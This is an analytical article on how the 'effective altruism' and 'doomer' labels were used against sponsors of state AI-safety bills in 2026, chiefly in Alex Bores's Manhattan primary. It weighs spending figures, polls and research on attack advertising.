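The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* made the charge against HB 286 without the words "effective altruism". It reported many of the same facts, including the cheque, the poll, Curtis and Beckstead, but presented them simply as left-wing influence on a Republican state. It traced Encode's money to the Omidyar Network and the Heising-Simons Foundation, both ordinary liberal philanthropies. It also said that some of Encode's staff listed pronouns on LinkedIn and that its founder had once interned on a left-wing Democrat's campaign. It called Moskovitz a "Democratic megadonor".

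Moskovitz has given heavily to Democrats, including a pledge of $20 million to help defeat Trump in 2016. A Republican legislator might reasonably want to know that before accepting help from groups he funds. But the source of the money doesn't make a disclosure rule left-wing, and conservatives disagreed about this one. The same outlet, the Washington Examiner, published a defence of the bill, *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation*, which stressed that HB 286 created no new agency and gave trial lawyers no new right to sue.

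The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* extended the argument from bills to activists. It targeted Humans First, which describes itself as a nonpartisan movement to give ordinary people a say over AI. Two employees of the Center for AI Safety, which has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, had incorporated the group. Joe Allen, an associate of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, joined as a co-founder. If this account is right, Humans First should have told its supporters about its origins.

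Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, two of the best-known voices on the American right, had signed a declaration calling for limits on AI, which was a difficulty for this argument. The Dossier conceded that their distrust of AI might well be genuine, with conservative and religious roots, but said that the organisers "harvested" these views. They probably did, as organisers of any coalition do.

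The Bull Moose Project, a populist conservative group, made a cruder version of the charge. In *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, its president, Buzzetti, claimed that effective altruist groups backed by Anthropic had already spent $6 billion supporting Democrats and left-wing causes. AI super PACs on every side had raised $107 million for the 2026 federal races by August, according to Jenkins (2026) in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*. Buzzetti's figure is 56 times that sum. It is hard to see how anyone could reach it without counting the movement's charitable grants, such as those for malaria nets, as support for left-wing causes.

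Buzzetti also claimed that 99.8 per cent of political donations from Anthropic's founders, board and employees went to Democrats. Even if that is true, the figure omits the company's own gifts to Public First Action, which announced $15 million in July to help a dozen Republican members of Congress. The press release named no state legislator, but it offered briefings to policymakers and journalists, so its claims could reach state legislators without appearing in any advertisement.

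Republicans thus heard that AI safety was a Democratic billionaire's project disguised as child protection. In Manhattan, where voters would approve of giving millions to defeat Trump, Think Big invoked Bankman-Fried instead, then dropped effective altruism and focused on Palantir's work for ICE. Bankman-Fried had also been a prominent Democratic donor, but Think Big wanted Democrats to remember him as a criminal.

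### Scott Wiener

Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had faced the charge more than anyone else. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his 2024 bill, SB 1047, which *Reason* attacked. In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which relied mainly on disclosure, and Newsom signed it.

When Wiener ran for Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress in 2026, an opponent could easily have revived the accusation. *Reason* had already published most of it, and effective altruists were once again raising money publicly. *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener*, an October 2025 appeal on LessWrong, was by the same essayist who urged readers to give to Bores. The essayist was "super excited" about Wiener but slightly preferred Bores, because it was clearer that Bores would keep prioritizing AI safety.

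No known attack on Wiener during the campaign used the effective altruism label. His rivals accused him of being too friendly to AI companies. Saikat Chakrabarti, a former chief of staff to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, claimed that Wiener had worked with the "AI lobby" to water down California's rules and was getting a huge super PAC as his reward. New India Abroad quoted Chakrabarti complaining that a penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, an amount he said the companies spend "every 20 minutes". Chakrabarti spent at least $8.8 million himself and finished third in the June primary with 18 per cent, according to Mission Local.

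The attacks from the left continued into the general election. *Wiener's racist, sexist Anthropic AI chatbot attacks Chan* (2026), published by the local news site 48 Hills, objected to a Wiener campaign website that used Anthropic's Claude to imitate his remaining opponent, Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors. The article also described Wiener as "backed by Big Tech including Anthropic". Imitating an opponent with a chatbot is tasteless, but it is weak evidence of who backs a candidate, since anyone can pay to use Claude.

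Chan lost despite Pelosi's endorsement. Torrez and Seldon (2026), in *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*, reported that she conceded on 4 November. Zhou and Gilman (2026), in *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, report that at least $18 million was spent in support of Wiener and $5 million in support of Chan. They also credit his experience and early start for the win.

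Wiener may have escaped the label partly because Leading the Future largely left him alone. Nearly all of its spending against Democrats through mid-2026 targeted Bores. The candidates running against Wiener also had a better argument for San Francisco, where a progressive gains more by calling a rival soft on AI companies than by calling him afraid of AI.

### Opposition without the label

Elsewhere, industry groups and the White House fought AI bills with more ordinary tactics. Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat who leads the state AI task force with Fiefia, told AP that 166 of Vermont's 482 registered lobbyists, about a third, had weighed in on her data privacy bill. The governor vetoed it. Priestley complained of "an army of full-time lobbyists", but neither she nor Fiefia described anyone attacking them as effective altruists.

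Colorado passed the country's first comprehensive AI law in 2024, and it was the only state Trump named in his December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. The Colorado law deals with discrimination by automated systems, and Trump complained in the order that it might force AI models to give false answers. An opponent who wants to call such a law ideological will sooner call it "woke" than "doomer". Much the same is true of the Vermont privacy bill, since effective altruists have shown little interest in either subject.

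No bill's sponsor in Illinois, Michigan, Louisiana or Missouri is known to have faced the effective altruism charge, though a remark in a committee room or a local mailer could easily have gone unreported. In Illinois, super PACs attacked Robert Peters, a Democratic state senator running for Congress. The 21st Show, a public radio programme, discussed his race alongside heavy spending against progressives by crypto, AI and pro-Israel interests, but there is no sign that anyone used the label. In Michigan, Leading the Future endorsed the Speaker of the House and three other Republicans. AP reported that AI bills in Louisiana and Missouri stalled because of resistance from the Trump administration.

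Most of the AI money in state races came from Meta and Google, and much of the industry's spending went to electing friendly candidates, according to Jenkins. Campaigns of that kind have little reason to accuse a safety bill's sponsor of effective altruism.

One Utah candidate did object to AI safety money, but without using the effective altruism label. In a Republican primary for Congress, Phil Lyman attacked Representative Celeste Maloy over nearly $880,000 in advertising from Defending Our Values, the Republican arm of the Public First network. KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* reports his reply to the point that she could not legally coordinate with the group: "You don't need to coordinate with someone to know they're buying your steak dinner." He was making the capture version of the charge in plain language, with Anthropic as the villain.

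### A coordinated line or a habit of speech?

| Legislator | Bill | Accuser and charge | Channel | How the legislator fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (D), New York | RAISE Act | Josh Vlasto: part of a "'doomer' ecosystem" | Interviews, some advertising | Bill signed after amendment; lost primary |
| Doug Fiefia (R), Utah | HB 286 | The Dossier: recruited by a left-wing effective altruist network | Newsletter | Bill died; won state Senate seat |
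| Scott Wiener (D), California | SB 1047 | *Reason*: the bill of a radical effective altruist faction | Magazine | Bill vetoed |
| Scott Wiener (D), 2026 campaign | SB 53 | Saikat Chakrabarti: rewarded by the "AI lobby"; no effective altruism charge known | Posts and interviews | Won seat in Congress |
| Monique Priestley (D), Vermont | Data privacy bill | Industry lobbyists; no effective altruism charge known | Lobbying | Bill vetoed |

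Nothing connects the coverage in The Dossier or the Washington Examiner to Leading the Future, though there are some grounds for suspecting coordination. Both outlets cited the same cheque, the same lobbyist and the same seven years of Beckstead's career. The Bull Moose Project was offering briefings on effective altruism, and Leading the Future has admitted that outside vendors working for its network used anonymous accounts and apparently an automated news site. But the Washington Examiner wrote that the groups' role in Utah had "so far gone unreported", which suggests that it published first, so The Dossier could have read its article.

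The behaviour of Fiefia's most powerful opponents is better evidence of whether the industry and its allies had agreed on a line. The White House, McCay and Leading the Future all opposed Fiefia or his bill, but none is known to have used the charge. A Republican primary in Utah was the obvious place to use it, since "Democratic billionaires wrote his bill" would make a cheap and effective mailer. Sacks had been posting about a "Doomer Industrial Complex" since November 2025, so any writer who disliked AI regulation could pick up the idea without instructions. A shared habit of speech explains most of these cases, but not that of Bores, where a paid strategist made the charge while running the campaign to defeat him.

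## What happened in the Manhattan primary?

Micah Lasher won the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 with 41,940 votes, or 38.9 per cent. Bores came second with 37,637 (34.9 per cent). Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy with a large social media following, came third with 11,719 (10.9 per cent), and five other candidates shared nearly all the rest. Bores lost by 4,303 votes, so he would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters, about 2 per cent of all voters in the primary, had chosen him instead.

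People who followed the race disagreed about who had come out ahead. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) listed OpenAI among the night's winners, while The Verge's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) called the contest a draw. Brad Carson of Public First told The Information that the result was a "tactical defeat" for his side. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children.

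It was odd for opponents of state AI laws to celebrate Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, Axios reported, supports a moratorium on building data centres. In an interview with *The New Yorker*, Bores could not name one policy on which he and Lasher disagreed.

### How much the two sides spent

Published totals for the race range from about $21 million to more than $39 million because they include different groups. Leading the Future's network spent about $8 million against Bores. Sledge puts the two AI networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, which leaves roughly $13 million from the Public First network, the parent of Jobs and Democracy PAC.

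Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts the spending for Bores at $19 million by including other super PACs that supported him. The largest of these, Chris Larsen's You Can Push Back, spent $3.3 million, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). The $27 million in Rogelberg's title also includes the $8 million spent against Bores. WYSU also reports that AI and technology groups of every kind spent more than $29 million.

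*Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026) gives the largest total, more than $39 million in outside spending on the whole race. That includes $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who funded a super PAC supporting Lasher, once his aide.

Outside groups spent about $19 million to help Bores and about $18 million either to attack him or to help Lasher. Accounts of the AI money often mention Bloomberg only in passing, which makes the race look more lopsided than it was. By 3 June, Bores's own campaign had spent less than $1.9 million and Lasher's less than $1.6 million. George Conway, a former Republican lawyer known for his attacks on Donald Trump, had spent $5.7 million by then but finished fifth with 6 per cent of the vote.

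### Polls and cumulative spending

The table shows each poll with the latest spending total reported at about the same time. Most polls came from firms that work for campaigns. Emerson conducted its poll for the television station PIX11. Percentages are of likely Democratic primary voters, except in the last row, which gives the election result.

| Dates | Poll | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Undecided | Spent against Bores | Spent for Bores |
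|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–9 February | Schoen Cooperman | 9 | 8 | 23 | 33 | $1.1m (19 February) | $0.45m (19 February) |
| 22–25 February | Schoen Cooperman, for Leading the Future | 11 | 6 | 23 | 36 | as above | as above |
| 26–27 February | Public Policy Polling, for Public First Action | 20 | 19 | 18 | 30 | as above | as above |
| 25 February–2 March | Conway campaign, first poll | 11 | 11 | 25 | 33 | $1.95m (early March) | $0.6m (early March) |
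| 9–13 March | Hart Research | 19 | 14 | 22 | 31 | as above | as above |
| 16–22 April | Honan Strategy Group | 19 | 28 | 20 | 23 | not reported | not reported |
| 6–9 May | Hart Research | 21 | 20 | 17 | 28 | $2.4m (late May) | more than $2.4m |
| 12–14 May | Conway campaign, second poll | 26 | 23 | 14 | 20, including minor candidates | as above | as above |
| 11–15 May | Tavern Research | 20 | 16 | 17 | 28 | as above | as above |
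| 16–17 May | Emerson | 20 | 22 | 11 | 32 | as above | as above |
| 23 June | Result | 35 | 39 | 11 | – | $8m | $19m |

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. This is plausible, since Bores was a little-known assemblyman, but none of these polls can confirm it. The earliest dates from February, two months after Think Big's first advertisement, and is the only one with Bores below 10 per cent.

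The late February polls differ by more than chance is likely to explain. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that each network shared a poll that favoured its side. Public First Action's poll had Bores leading with 20 per cent, while Leading the Future's had him third with 11 per cent, behind Schlossberg and Conway and ahead of Lasher.

Conway's pollster, GQR, also found Bores at 11 percent in *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026). The firms probably differed in how they worded the question or decided who was likely to vote.

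Anyone can therefore make Bores's gain look larger or smaller by choosing a different starting poll. His support nearly doubled between Leading the Future's February poll and Emerson's May poll, but did not grow between Public First Action's poll and Emerson's. Comparing polls by the same firm is safer. Conway's pollster found that Bores rose from 11 to 26 per cent between late February and mid-May, partly because fewer voters were undecided, while Hart found a rise of only 19 to 21 per cent between March and May.

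Lasher also rose in both pairs of polls, from 11 to 23 per cent and from 14 to 20 per cent, although no AI super PAC was attacking him. Among voters who chose one of the two assemblymen, Bores had 50 per cent in Conway's first poll and 47 per cent on election day. Both men gained as voters made up their minds and Schlossberg's early lead faded. The attacks may have helped Bores keep up with a better-connected rival, but the polls don't show him pulling away from Lasher.

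An Emerson College poll in mid-May put Lasher two points ahead of Bores. With 425 respondents, the margin of error on that gap was about six points, so either man could have been leading. Most of the money came later, as reported spending against Bores rose from $2.4 million to $8 million and spending for him rose even more. In the five weeks after the poll, Bores gained 15 points and Lasher 17, so voters who had been undecided or changed their minds split almost evenly between them.

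### The case that the attacks backfired

Bores was little known outside his Assembly district when he entered the race in October 2025. *AI tried to bury this politician* (Nguyen, 2026) quotes Lis Smith, who ran Pete Buttigieg's 2020 presidential campaign, calling the attention from Leading the Future "a gift". Smith said that New York is the most expensive media market in the country and that Bores was getting airtime there that somebody else had paid for. His own campaign did not place its first advertisement until 11 May.

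Some supporters of Bores's opponents agreed that the spending against him was helping him. Chris Coffey, a Democratic strategist backing Lasher, said he had sometimes wondered whether the anti-Bores group "was in cahoots with him", according to *AI spending reshapes race to replace Jerry Nadler* (2026), a *Politico* story. Representative Pat Ryan, who endorsed Bores partly because of the fight over AI, thought the spending was "10x backfiring". Coffey's remark is stronger evidence than Ryan's because he had no obvious reason to flatter Bores.

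Nguyen reports that the Bores campaign's internal polling found greater support for Bores among people who had heard criticism of him, but gives no figures or question wording. The finding would be decent evidence that the criticism helped him if the pollster read attacks to a random half of the sample and compared the halves. It would be much weaker evidence if the pollster merely asked who had seen the attacks, because people who notice political advertising also tend to follow politics and may have liked Bores already. Campaigns also have good reason to publicise a finding like this and withhold the opposite one.

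Alyssa Cass, the campaign's spokeswoman, gave a plausible account of how the attacks could backfire. She told Nguyen that the campaign had expected to struggle to make voters care about AI regulation, but that Leading the Future's advertisements made them care by leading them to ask who was paying for the ads and why. On this account, Bores benefited from who was attacking him, and the specific charge mattered little.

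The day before the vote, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that Fairshake's method worked for crypto because most voters pay no attention to crypto, whereas Americans are beginning to care intensely about AI. Intense concern about AI is a doubtful explanation for the primary result, however. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey in which AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues, although it had risen the most in importance. Voters may have disliked billionaires' interference without having strong opinions about AI.

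Vlasto, however, told *Politico* that any support Bores had came from investments by Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds, who had been with him from the beginning. AI safety donors were indeed raising money for Bores in October, a month before Leading the Future named him as a target. But Larsen said he gave because of the threats against Bores. Without the attacks, Bores would probably still have had the safety donors, but far less super PAC money and national press.

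### The case that the attacks worked

Even if the attacks made Bores famous, they could have kept him from winning. The later advertisements reached voters who already knew his name, and publicity helps a candidate less at that stage. The margin was also small enough that Leading the Future's spending would account for all of it if every $1,900 or so added one vote to Lasher's lead.

Think Big's spending is some evidence that it thought the advertising was useful. It slowed its spending at the end of April, when the press was already calling the campaign a gift to Bores, and then resumed it. By the primary it had spent more than three times its reported total from May. But a group that wants to frighten other politicians may prefer to keep attacking even if the attacks aren't changing votes, because stopping would look like giving up.

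Leading the Future did not claim credit for the defeat when Axios asked. Vlasto said only that the group would continue to back candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took the lack of celebration as a sign that the group knew it was not responsible. That reads too much into a short statement, since boasting would have been awkward when the seat was going to another sponsor of the RAISE Act.

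Bores called the spending an attempt to make an example of the race and said his opponents had learned "just how ready people are to push back". He put their spending at more than $10 million, compared with $8 million in the published tallies.

A race in Illinois the same year shows why a win or a loss alone proves little. *Politico* reported that a crypto-backed super PAC spent $10 million against Lieutenant Governor Juliana Stratton in her run for the Senate. She won by close to 100,000 votes, but Governor J.B. Pritzker had spent heavily to support her, much as others did for Bores.

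### Lasher's advantages

Lasher had good prospects without any help from Leading the Future. Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and Governor Hochul both endorsed him, and he had worked for both of them and for Bloomberg. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) reports that he presented himself as the most experienced candidate. He had joined the Assembly two years after Bores, so the claim was based on his long career as an aide.

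Lasher, who represents the West Side in the Assembly, also had a geographic advantage over Bores, who represents the East Side. West Side Spirit's *Will NY-12’s Democratic Primary Be Another Battle* (2026) observed that West Side candidates had won recent Manhattan races between the two sides. In 2022, for instance, Nadler beat Carolyn Maloney, the East Side's congresswoman, after redistricting put them in the same seat. Maloney endorsed Bores in 2026 and attended his election-night party.

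Hong, Wuthmann and Bergin (2026), in *Voter data shows lower turnout, but pockets of engagement boosted insurgent candidates*, found that more people voted in the 67th Assembly District than in any other part of the congressional district. The Assembly district covers much of the Upper West Side, where Lasher was strong, and Hell's Kitchen, most of which went to Bores. Bores also won Kips Bay, Hudson Yards and Midtown, where voters tend to be younger. But Lasher won many Upper East Side precincts that observers had expected Bores to win.

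The Upper East Side result is consistent with damage from the attacks, but it fits the other explanations just as well. Voters there knew Bores best, and Lasher had no home advantage. However, Think Big advertised across the whole district, so there is no neighbourhood without its ads to compare, and an older, more moderate electorate might have preferred Lasher anyway. John Mollenkopf, a political scientist, told Hong and colleagues that Hell's Kitchen, Chelsea and Hudson Yards were "Google land", full of young technology workers who probably knew about Bores's background and the super PACs. That is a reasonable guess about why Bores did well there, but precinct totals can't show what individual voters knew.

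Voters' age probably affected the result. A Siena poll for AARP New York, released twelve days before the vote, showed Lasher leading Bores 32 to 21 per cent among likely voters aged 50 and over, whose main concerns were Social Security and affordability. Since Lasher won by only four points overall, Bores probably did better among younger voters, and fewer of them turned out. Hong and colleagues put turnout in the district at 19 per cent, about 13 points lower than in the 2025 mayoral primary, but found that turnout among voters over 75 had fallen by less than five points.

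For months, political bettors had expected Lasher to win. In March, Transformer noted that prediction markets gave him a large lead even though none of the three recent polls had him in first place. The bettors may have reasoned that Nadler's endorsement and the West Side vote would matter more once voters started paying attention.

### Did the money for Bores hurt him?

By June, Bores had more AI money behind him than any other candidate. His rivals Lasher and Schlossberg attacked him over his backers at the first televised debate, on 4 June. According to Fortune (2026), Lasher said that Bores wanted to tell voters only "half the story", about the AI company spending millions to defeat him, and leave out Anthropic.

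This was a version of the capture charge, and it was more convincing from Lasher than from Vlasto. Voters could dismiss Vlasto as a spokesman for a rival set of AI investors, but Lasher had supported the same AI law as Bores without attracting the same money. Bores could reply that Lasher also had a billionaire ally, Bloomberg. Cameron Kasky, an activist who had dropped out of the race, told *Politico* that being attacked by "evil AI overlords" was probably more helpful than an alliance with Bloomberg. But many older Manhattan voters knew Bloomberg as a former mayor and had voted for him.

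No published poll shows how many voters Bores lost over Anthropic. His rivals may also have attacked him at the debate because he was a strong candidate, since candidates usually attack whoever they fear most. The totals suggest that the later spending did little to help him. Super PACs supporting Bores spent about $500 for every vote he received, and he still finished slightly further behind than he had been in Emerson's poll. Some of that money may have offset the attacks, in which case he would have done worse without it.

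### Could the effective altruism charge have decided the race?

The known messages about effective altruism, including the Bankman-Fried mailer, probably accounted for less than a tenth of Leading the Future's $8 million. If every dollar spent on the attacks was equally effective, these messages could have changed the winner only if the whole campaign moved the margin by more than 43,000 votes, or 40 percentage points, and nobody believes it had that large an effect. The assumption of equal effect is crude, and voters may have remembered a picture of Bankman-Fried in prison clothes longer than a complaint about Palantir. But to change the winner, the picture would have had to be many times more effective per dollar than the other attacks, and Think Big showed it to voters six months before the primary.

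The charge also reached people through the news. In May, Vlasto told Nguyen that Bores was "bought and sold" by Anthropic, its investors and the "Effective Altruist community", among others. The accusation appeared in an article about how the attacks were helping Bores, which also explained who was paying for them. Such coverage could have helped or hurt Bores, and any effect would be impossible to separate from the effect of reading that AI billionaires were trying to defeat him.

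Lasher's victory weighs against the idea that voters were punishing support for AI safety laws, because he co-sponsored the RAISE Act. The label itself could still have hurt Bores. A voter might have liked the law but distrusted Bores's donors, and Lasher would have been the natural alternative. At the debate, though, Lasher talked about Anthropic's money. He would have had trouble calling Bores a doomer over a law they had both sponsored.

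Think Big could have measured the charge's effect fairly cheaply by leaving randomly chosen households off the list for the mailers that called Bores a doomer and then polling both groups, as campaigns sometimes do. The difference between the groups would have been an estimate of the message's effect, separate from Palantir, Anthropic, Bloomberg and everything else that Manhattan voters heard that spring.

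## What do surveys and experiments say about a label few voters know?

Nobody has published a test of how the effective altruism charge affected Bores's support. But surveys show roughly how many people would have understood it, and political scientists have measured how much other attacks change votes. Together, these findings put rough limits on the effect the charge could have had in Manhattan.

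### Who knows what effective altruism is?

About 12 per cent of US adults say they have heard of effective altruism, but only 1 or 2 per cent can say roughly what it is. Both estimates come from a survey of about 5,600 adults that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to the movement, ran between February and April 2025. It asked people which terms on a list they had heard of, and estimated that 8 per cent of adults would pick "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up.

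Respondents who picked effective altruism and claimed at least a basic understanding of it then had to explain it. Between 1 and 2 per cent of adults knew the term if vague allusions to the movement's main ideas counted, and fewer than 1 per cent did if the answer had to refer unambiguously to those ideas or to people associated with the movement.

Polls that don't ask people to explain the term report much higher familiarity. In October 2023, as Bankman-Fried's trial began, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens about effective altruism and reported that 22 per cent were familiar with it. Rethink Priorities replied in *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* that this was "exceptionally unlikely to be true". In its own earlier survey of 6,130 people, 19 per cent claimed to know the term, but only 2.6 per cent passed checks of whether they did. The same article reports that Rethink Priorities'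 later polling found 3 per cent familiar by a looser test and about 1 per cent by a stricter one, so the collapse of FTX doesn't seem to have made the movement much better known.

Awareness of effective altruism was probably higher in NY-12 than nationally, because it rises with income and education and is highest among people aged 25 to 45. But it is lowest among people over 65, who vote heavily in primaries. Even if Manhattan's primary voters were five times as likely as other Americans to know the term, about nine in ten of them couldn't have explained it.

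Among people who know about effective altruism, 65 to 70 per cent told Rethink Priorities that they felt positive about it, and 20 to 28 per cent felt negative. Those who had also heard of FTX rated effective altruism lower. In the previous year's survey, *Pulse 2024*, nine people alluded to FTX when they explained what effective altruism was. All nine disliked the movement, and they made up more than half of the informed respondents who did. Nine is a very small number, and some of them may have disliked effective altruism before they associated it with FTX. Still, the result suggests that FTX was the right association for Think Big to exploit, if it could get voters to make the connection.

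Rethink Priorities also described the movement to people who hadn't heard of it, mentioning charity, evidence, global poverty, factory farming and risks from AI. Fifty-seven per cent responded positively and 7 per cent negatively. Among Democrats the figures were 67 and 4 per cent, and among Republicans 50 and 10, so the label could work somewhat better as an insult in Utah than in Manhattan. Sixty-seven per cent of Americans approved of YouGov's shorter definition.

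These flattering descriptions are a poor guide to how people would react to an attack. It is hard to object to doing good with evidence, and neither description mentioned human extinction or billionaires. But they do show that the name isn't an insult by itself, so an attacker has to explain why it should be one, and a 30-second advertisement leaves little time for that.

### "Doomer" and Bankman-Fried

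No known poll measures how many voters recognise "doomer". Unlike "effective altruist", the word sounds unflattering to somebody hearing it for the first time. But a voter who has never followed arguments about AI might think it means a pessimist about the climate, or about life in general.

Bankman-Fried is much better known than the movement he supported, though estimates vary. Rethink Priorities found that 20 per cent of adults had heard of him in early 2025, slightly fewer than the year before. YouGov's undated ratings page, *Sam Bankman-Fried*, puts the figure at 53 per cent. The two organisations probably asked in different ways, and people may recognise a name on its own that they would pass over in a list. Manhattan's voters may remember him better than most, since he was tried there.

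Most people who have an opinion of Sam Bankman-Fried dislike him. In December 2022, shortly after FTX collapsed, YouGov found that 36 per cent of Americans viewed him unfavourably, 16 per cent viewed him favourably, and 48 per cent had no opinion. By October 2023, 37 per cent viewed him unfavourably and 13 per cent favourably. (YouGov's article on that poll swaps these two figures, but it also notes that opinions of him had worsened, which fits only the order given here.) The picture of him in prison clothes could therefore have meant something to at least ten times as many people as the words "effective altruism", although it would still have puzzled many viewers.

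### Voters already worried about AI

Calling a candidate a doomer should work best on voters who think AI is nothing to worry about, and they are a minority. NBC News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Fifty-seven per cent said the risks were greater, and 34 per cent said the benefits were. Forty-six per cent had negative feelings about AI and 26 per cent had positive ones. AI's net rating was slightly worse than that of ICE, the agency Think Big was using to attack Bores at the time, though Manhattan Democrats would surely have ranked the two differently.

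Other polls also find more negative than positive views of AI, but the negative share depends on the wording. Gallup (2026) offered the answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 per cent chose it. Another 39 per cent thought it does more harm, up from 31 per cent a year earlier, and 9 per cent thought it does more good. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 61 per cent of Democrats viewed AI unfavourably. Pew Research Center (2026) found that more adults expect AI to have a negative effect on them than a positive one, even though about half now use chatbots.

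*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a presentation by the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research, comes closest to measuring the fears that "doomer" is meant to ridicule. In it, 69 per cent of Americans thought that an AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful, and 17 per cent thought it would be mostly beneficial. Respondents could have had lost jobs in mind as easily as extinction, so the result doesn't show that two thirds of Americans are doomers, but it does show that a candidate who calls advanced AI dangerous is expressing a common view.

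In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the technology policy think tank ITIF objected that the presentation led with a "science-fiction hypothetical" and buried a more balanced result, in which 44 per cent were optimistic about AI's future development and 41 per cent pessimistic. The complaint about emphasis is reasonable. However, on the same slide, when the question was about AI's long-term impact on society, only 18 per cent were optimistic and 39 per cent pessimistic. Wording affects the results so much that no single number deserves much trust, though the pessimists were clearly ahead in most of these polls.

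Evidence about support for safety rules is weaker, partly because people who want such rules commission many of the polls. The poll on Utah's HB 286, for example, came from the bill's own supporters. Blue Rose offered respondents a choice similar to Leading the Future's argument about China. In that poll, 58 per cent wanted the government to put helping workers who lose their jobs to AI first, even if that limited companies' profits, and 20 per cent preferred incentives to help America outcompete the world. But the second option also mentioned companies profiting "while eliminating jobs in the US", which few people would choose. When Blue Rose asked a more neutral question, 57 per cent said AI is advancing too fast and 2 per cent said too slowly.

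Voters can have opinions about AI without basing their votes on them. AI ranked 29th among Blue Rose's 39 issues, which suggests that it has low salience, political scientists' term for the weight an issue carries with voters. NBC News left AI off its list of the most important issues facing the country, so its poll didn't rank AI, but only 1 per cent of voters volunteered any issue that wasn't on the list. Inflation and threats to democracy each got 26 per cent. Adam Kovacevich, who founded a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that he was not convinced AI is a top priority for voters.

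Low salience may understate AI's influence if voters think of it as part of other issues. Blue Rose argues that they connect it with the cost of living and a system rigged for the rich. If so, Bores's complaint about billionaires would have a wider audience than the details of the RAISE Act. The connection doesn't obviously help the doomer charge, because most voters shared the worry that Bores was attacked for, and few of them voted on AI.

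### What attack advertisements do

*The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) tested whether attacks work, as political consultants tend to believe. It combined 294 findings from 111 studies that compared negative advertisements or campaigns with positive or less negative ones. The results were converted to a common scale, standard deviations, where researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 moderate. The table gives the averages after corrections for sample size and measurement error.

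| Outcome | Number of findings | Average effect of going negative |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the advertisement or campaign | 21 | 0.35 higher |
| Liking for the target | 31 | 0.14 lower |
| Liking for the attacker | 40 | 0.21 lower |
| Intention to vote for the attacker | 27 | 0.02 lower, indistinguishable from zero |
| Actual votes for the attacker | 16 | 0.04 lower, indistinguishable from zero |

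People remember attacks and think a little less of the target, but they also think less of the attacker, and the net effect on votes is close to zero. This is only partly reassuring for a candidate in Bores's position, because much of the backlash in these studies fell on a rival candidate, and Think Big was not on the ballot. Voters who disliked its ads could punish it only by supporting Bores.

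Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested whether advertisements work much better under some conditions than others. They ran 59 experiments on 34,000 people, using 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned a national sample to watch either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then asked how much people liked the candidate and how they would vote. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of its target by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on votes was too small to distinguish from zero.

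The results hardly varied. Attacks did about as well as praise, and Democrats, Republicans and independents reacted alike. This counts against the idea that an unusually clever message, such as a picture of Bankman-Fried, would do many times better than an ordinary one. However, none of the 49 advertisements tried to discredit a candidate by linking them to a philosophical movement. *Errata*, a later list of corrections, fixes eight errors but changes none of the conclusions.

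Field experiments, which test real campaigns rather than reactions in a survey, have shown even smaller effects. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier experiments with nine new ones, mostly on contact such as canvassing. Its best estimate of the effect on vote choice in general elections was zero. According to a summary by PoliSciData, the paper found persuasion in two circumstances. Campaigns persuaded voters when the opposing candidate had unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. Contact long before election day also persuaded voters when its effect was measured immediately, but that effect tended to fade. Any effect of Think Big's December advertisement therefore had plenty of time to fade before June.

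### Attacks from groups nobody has heard of

Attacks can be more effective when they come from an unfamiliar group. Dowling and Wichowsky (2015), in *Attacks without Consequence*, ran three experiments in which participants saw the same negative ad with different named sponsors. Candidates did better when a party or, especially, an outside group attacked for them. Deborah Brooks and Michael Murov also found that attacks by unknown groups were more effective than attacks by candidates, according to Washington Monthly's *Are attack ads by independent groups more effective* (2012), though their experiment used a fictitious race. Coppock and his co-authors found no such advantage for super PACs in 2016, perhaps because viewers already had firm opinions about Trump and Clinton.

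The advantage may shrink when voters learn who is paying. In an earlier experiment, Dowling and Wichowsky (2013) found that participants who were told about the donors behind an unknown group's attack were more supportive of the candidate under attack. They suggested, in a passage reprinted by Election Law Blog, that voters may discount a group's advertisement when they know more about the group.

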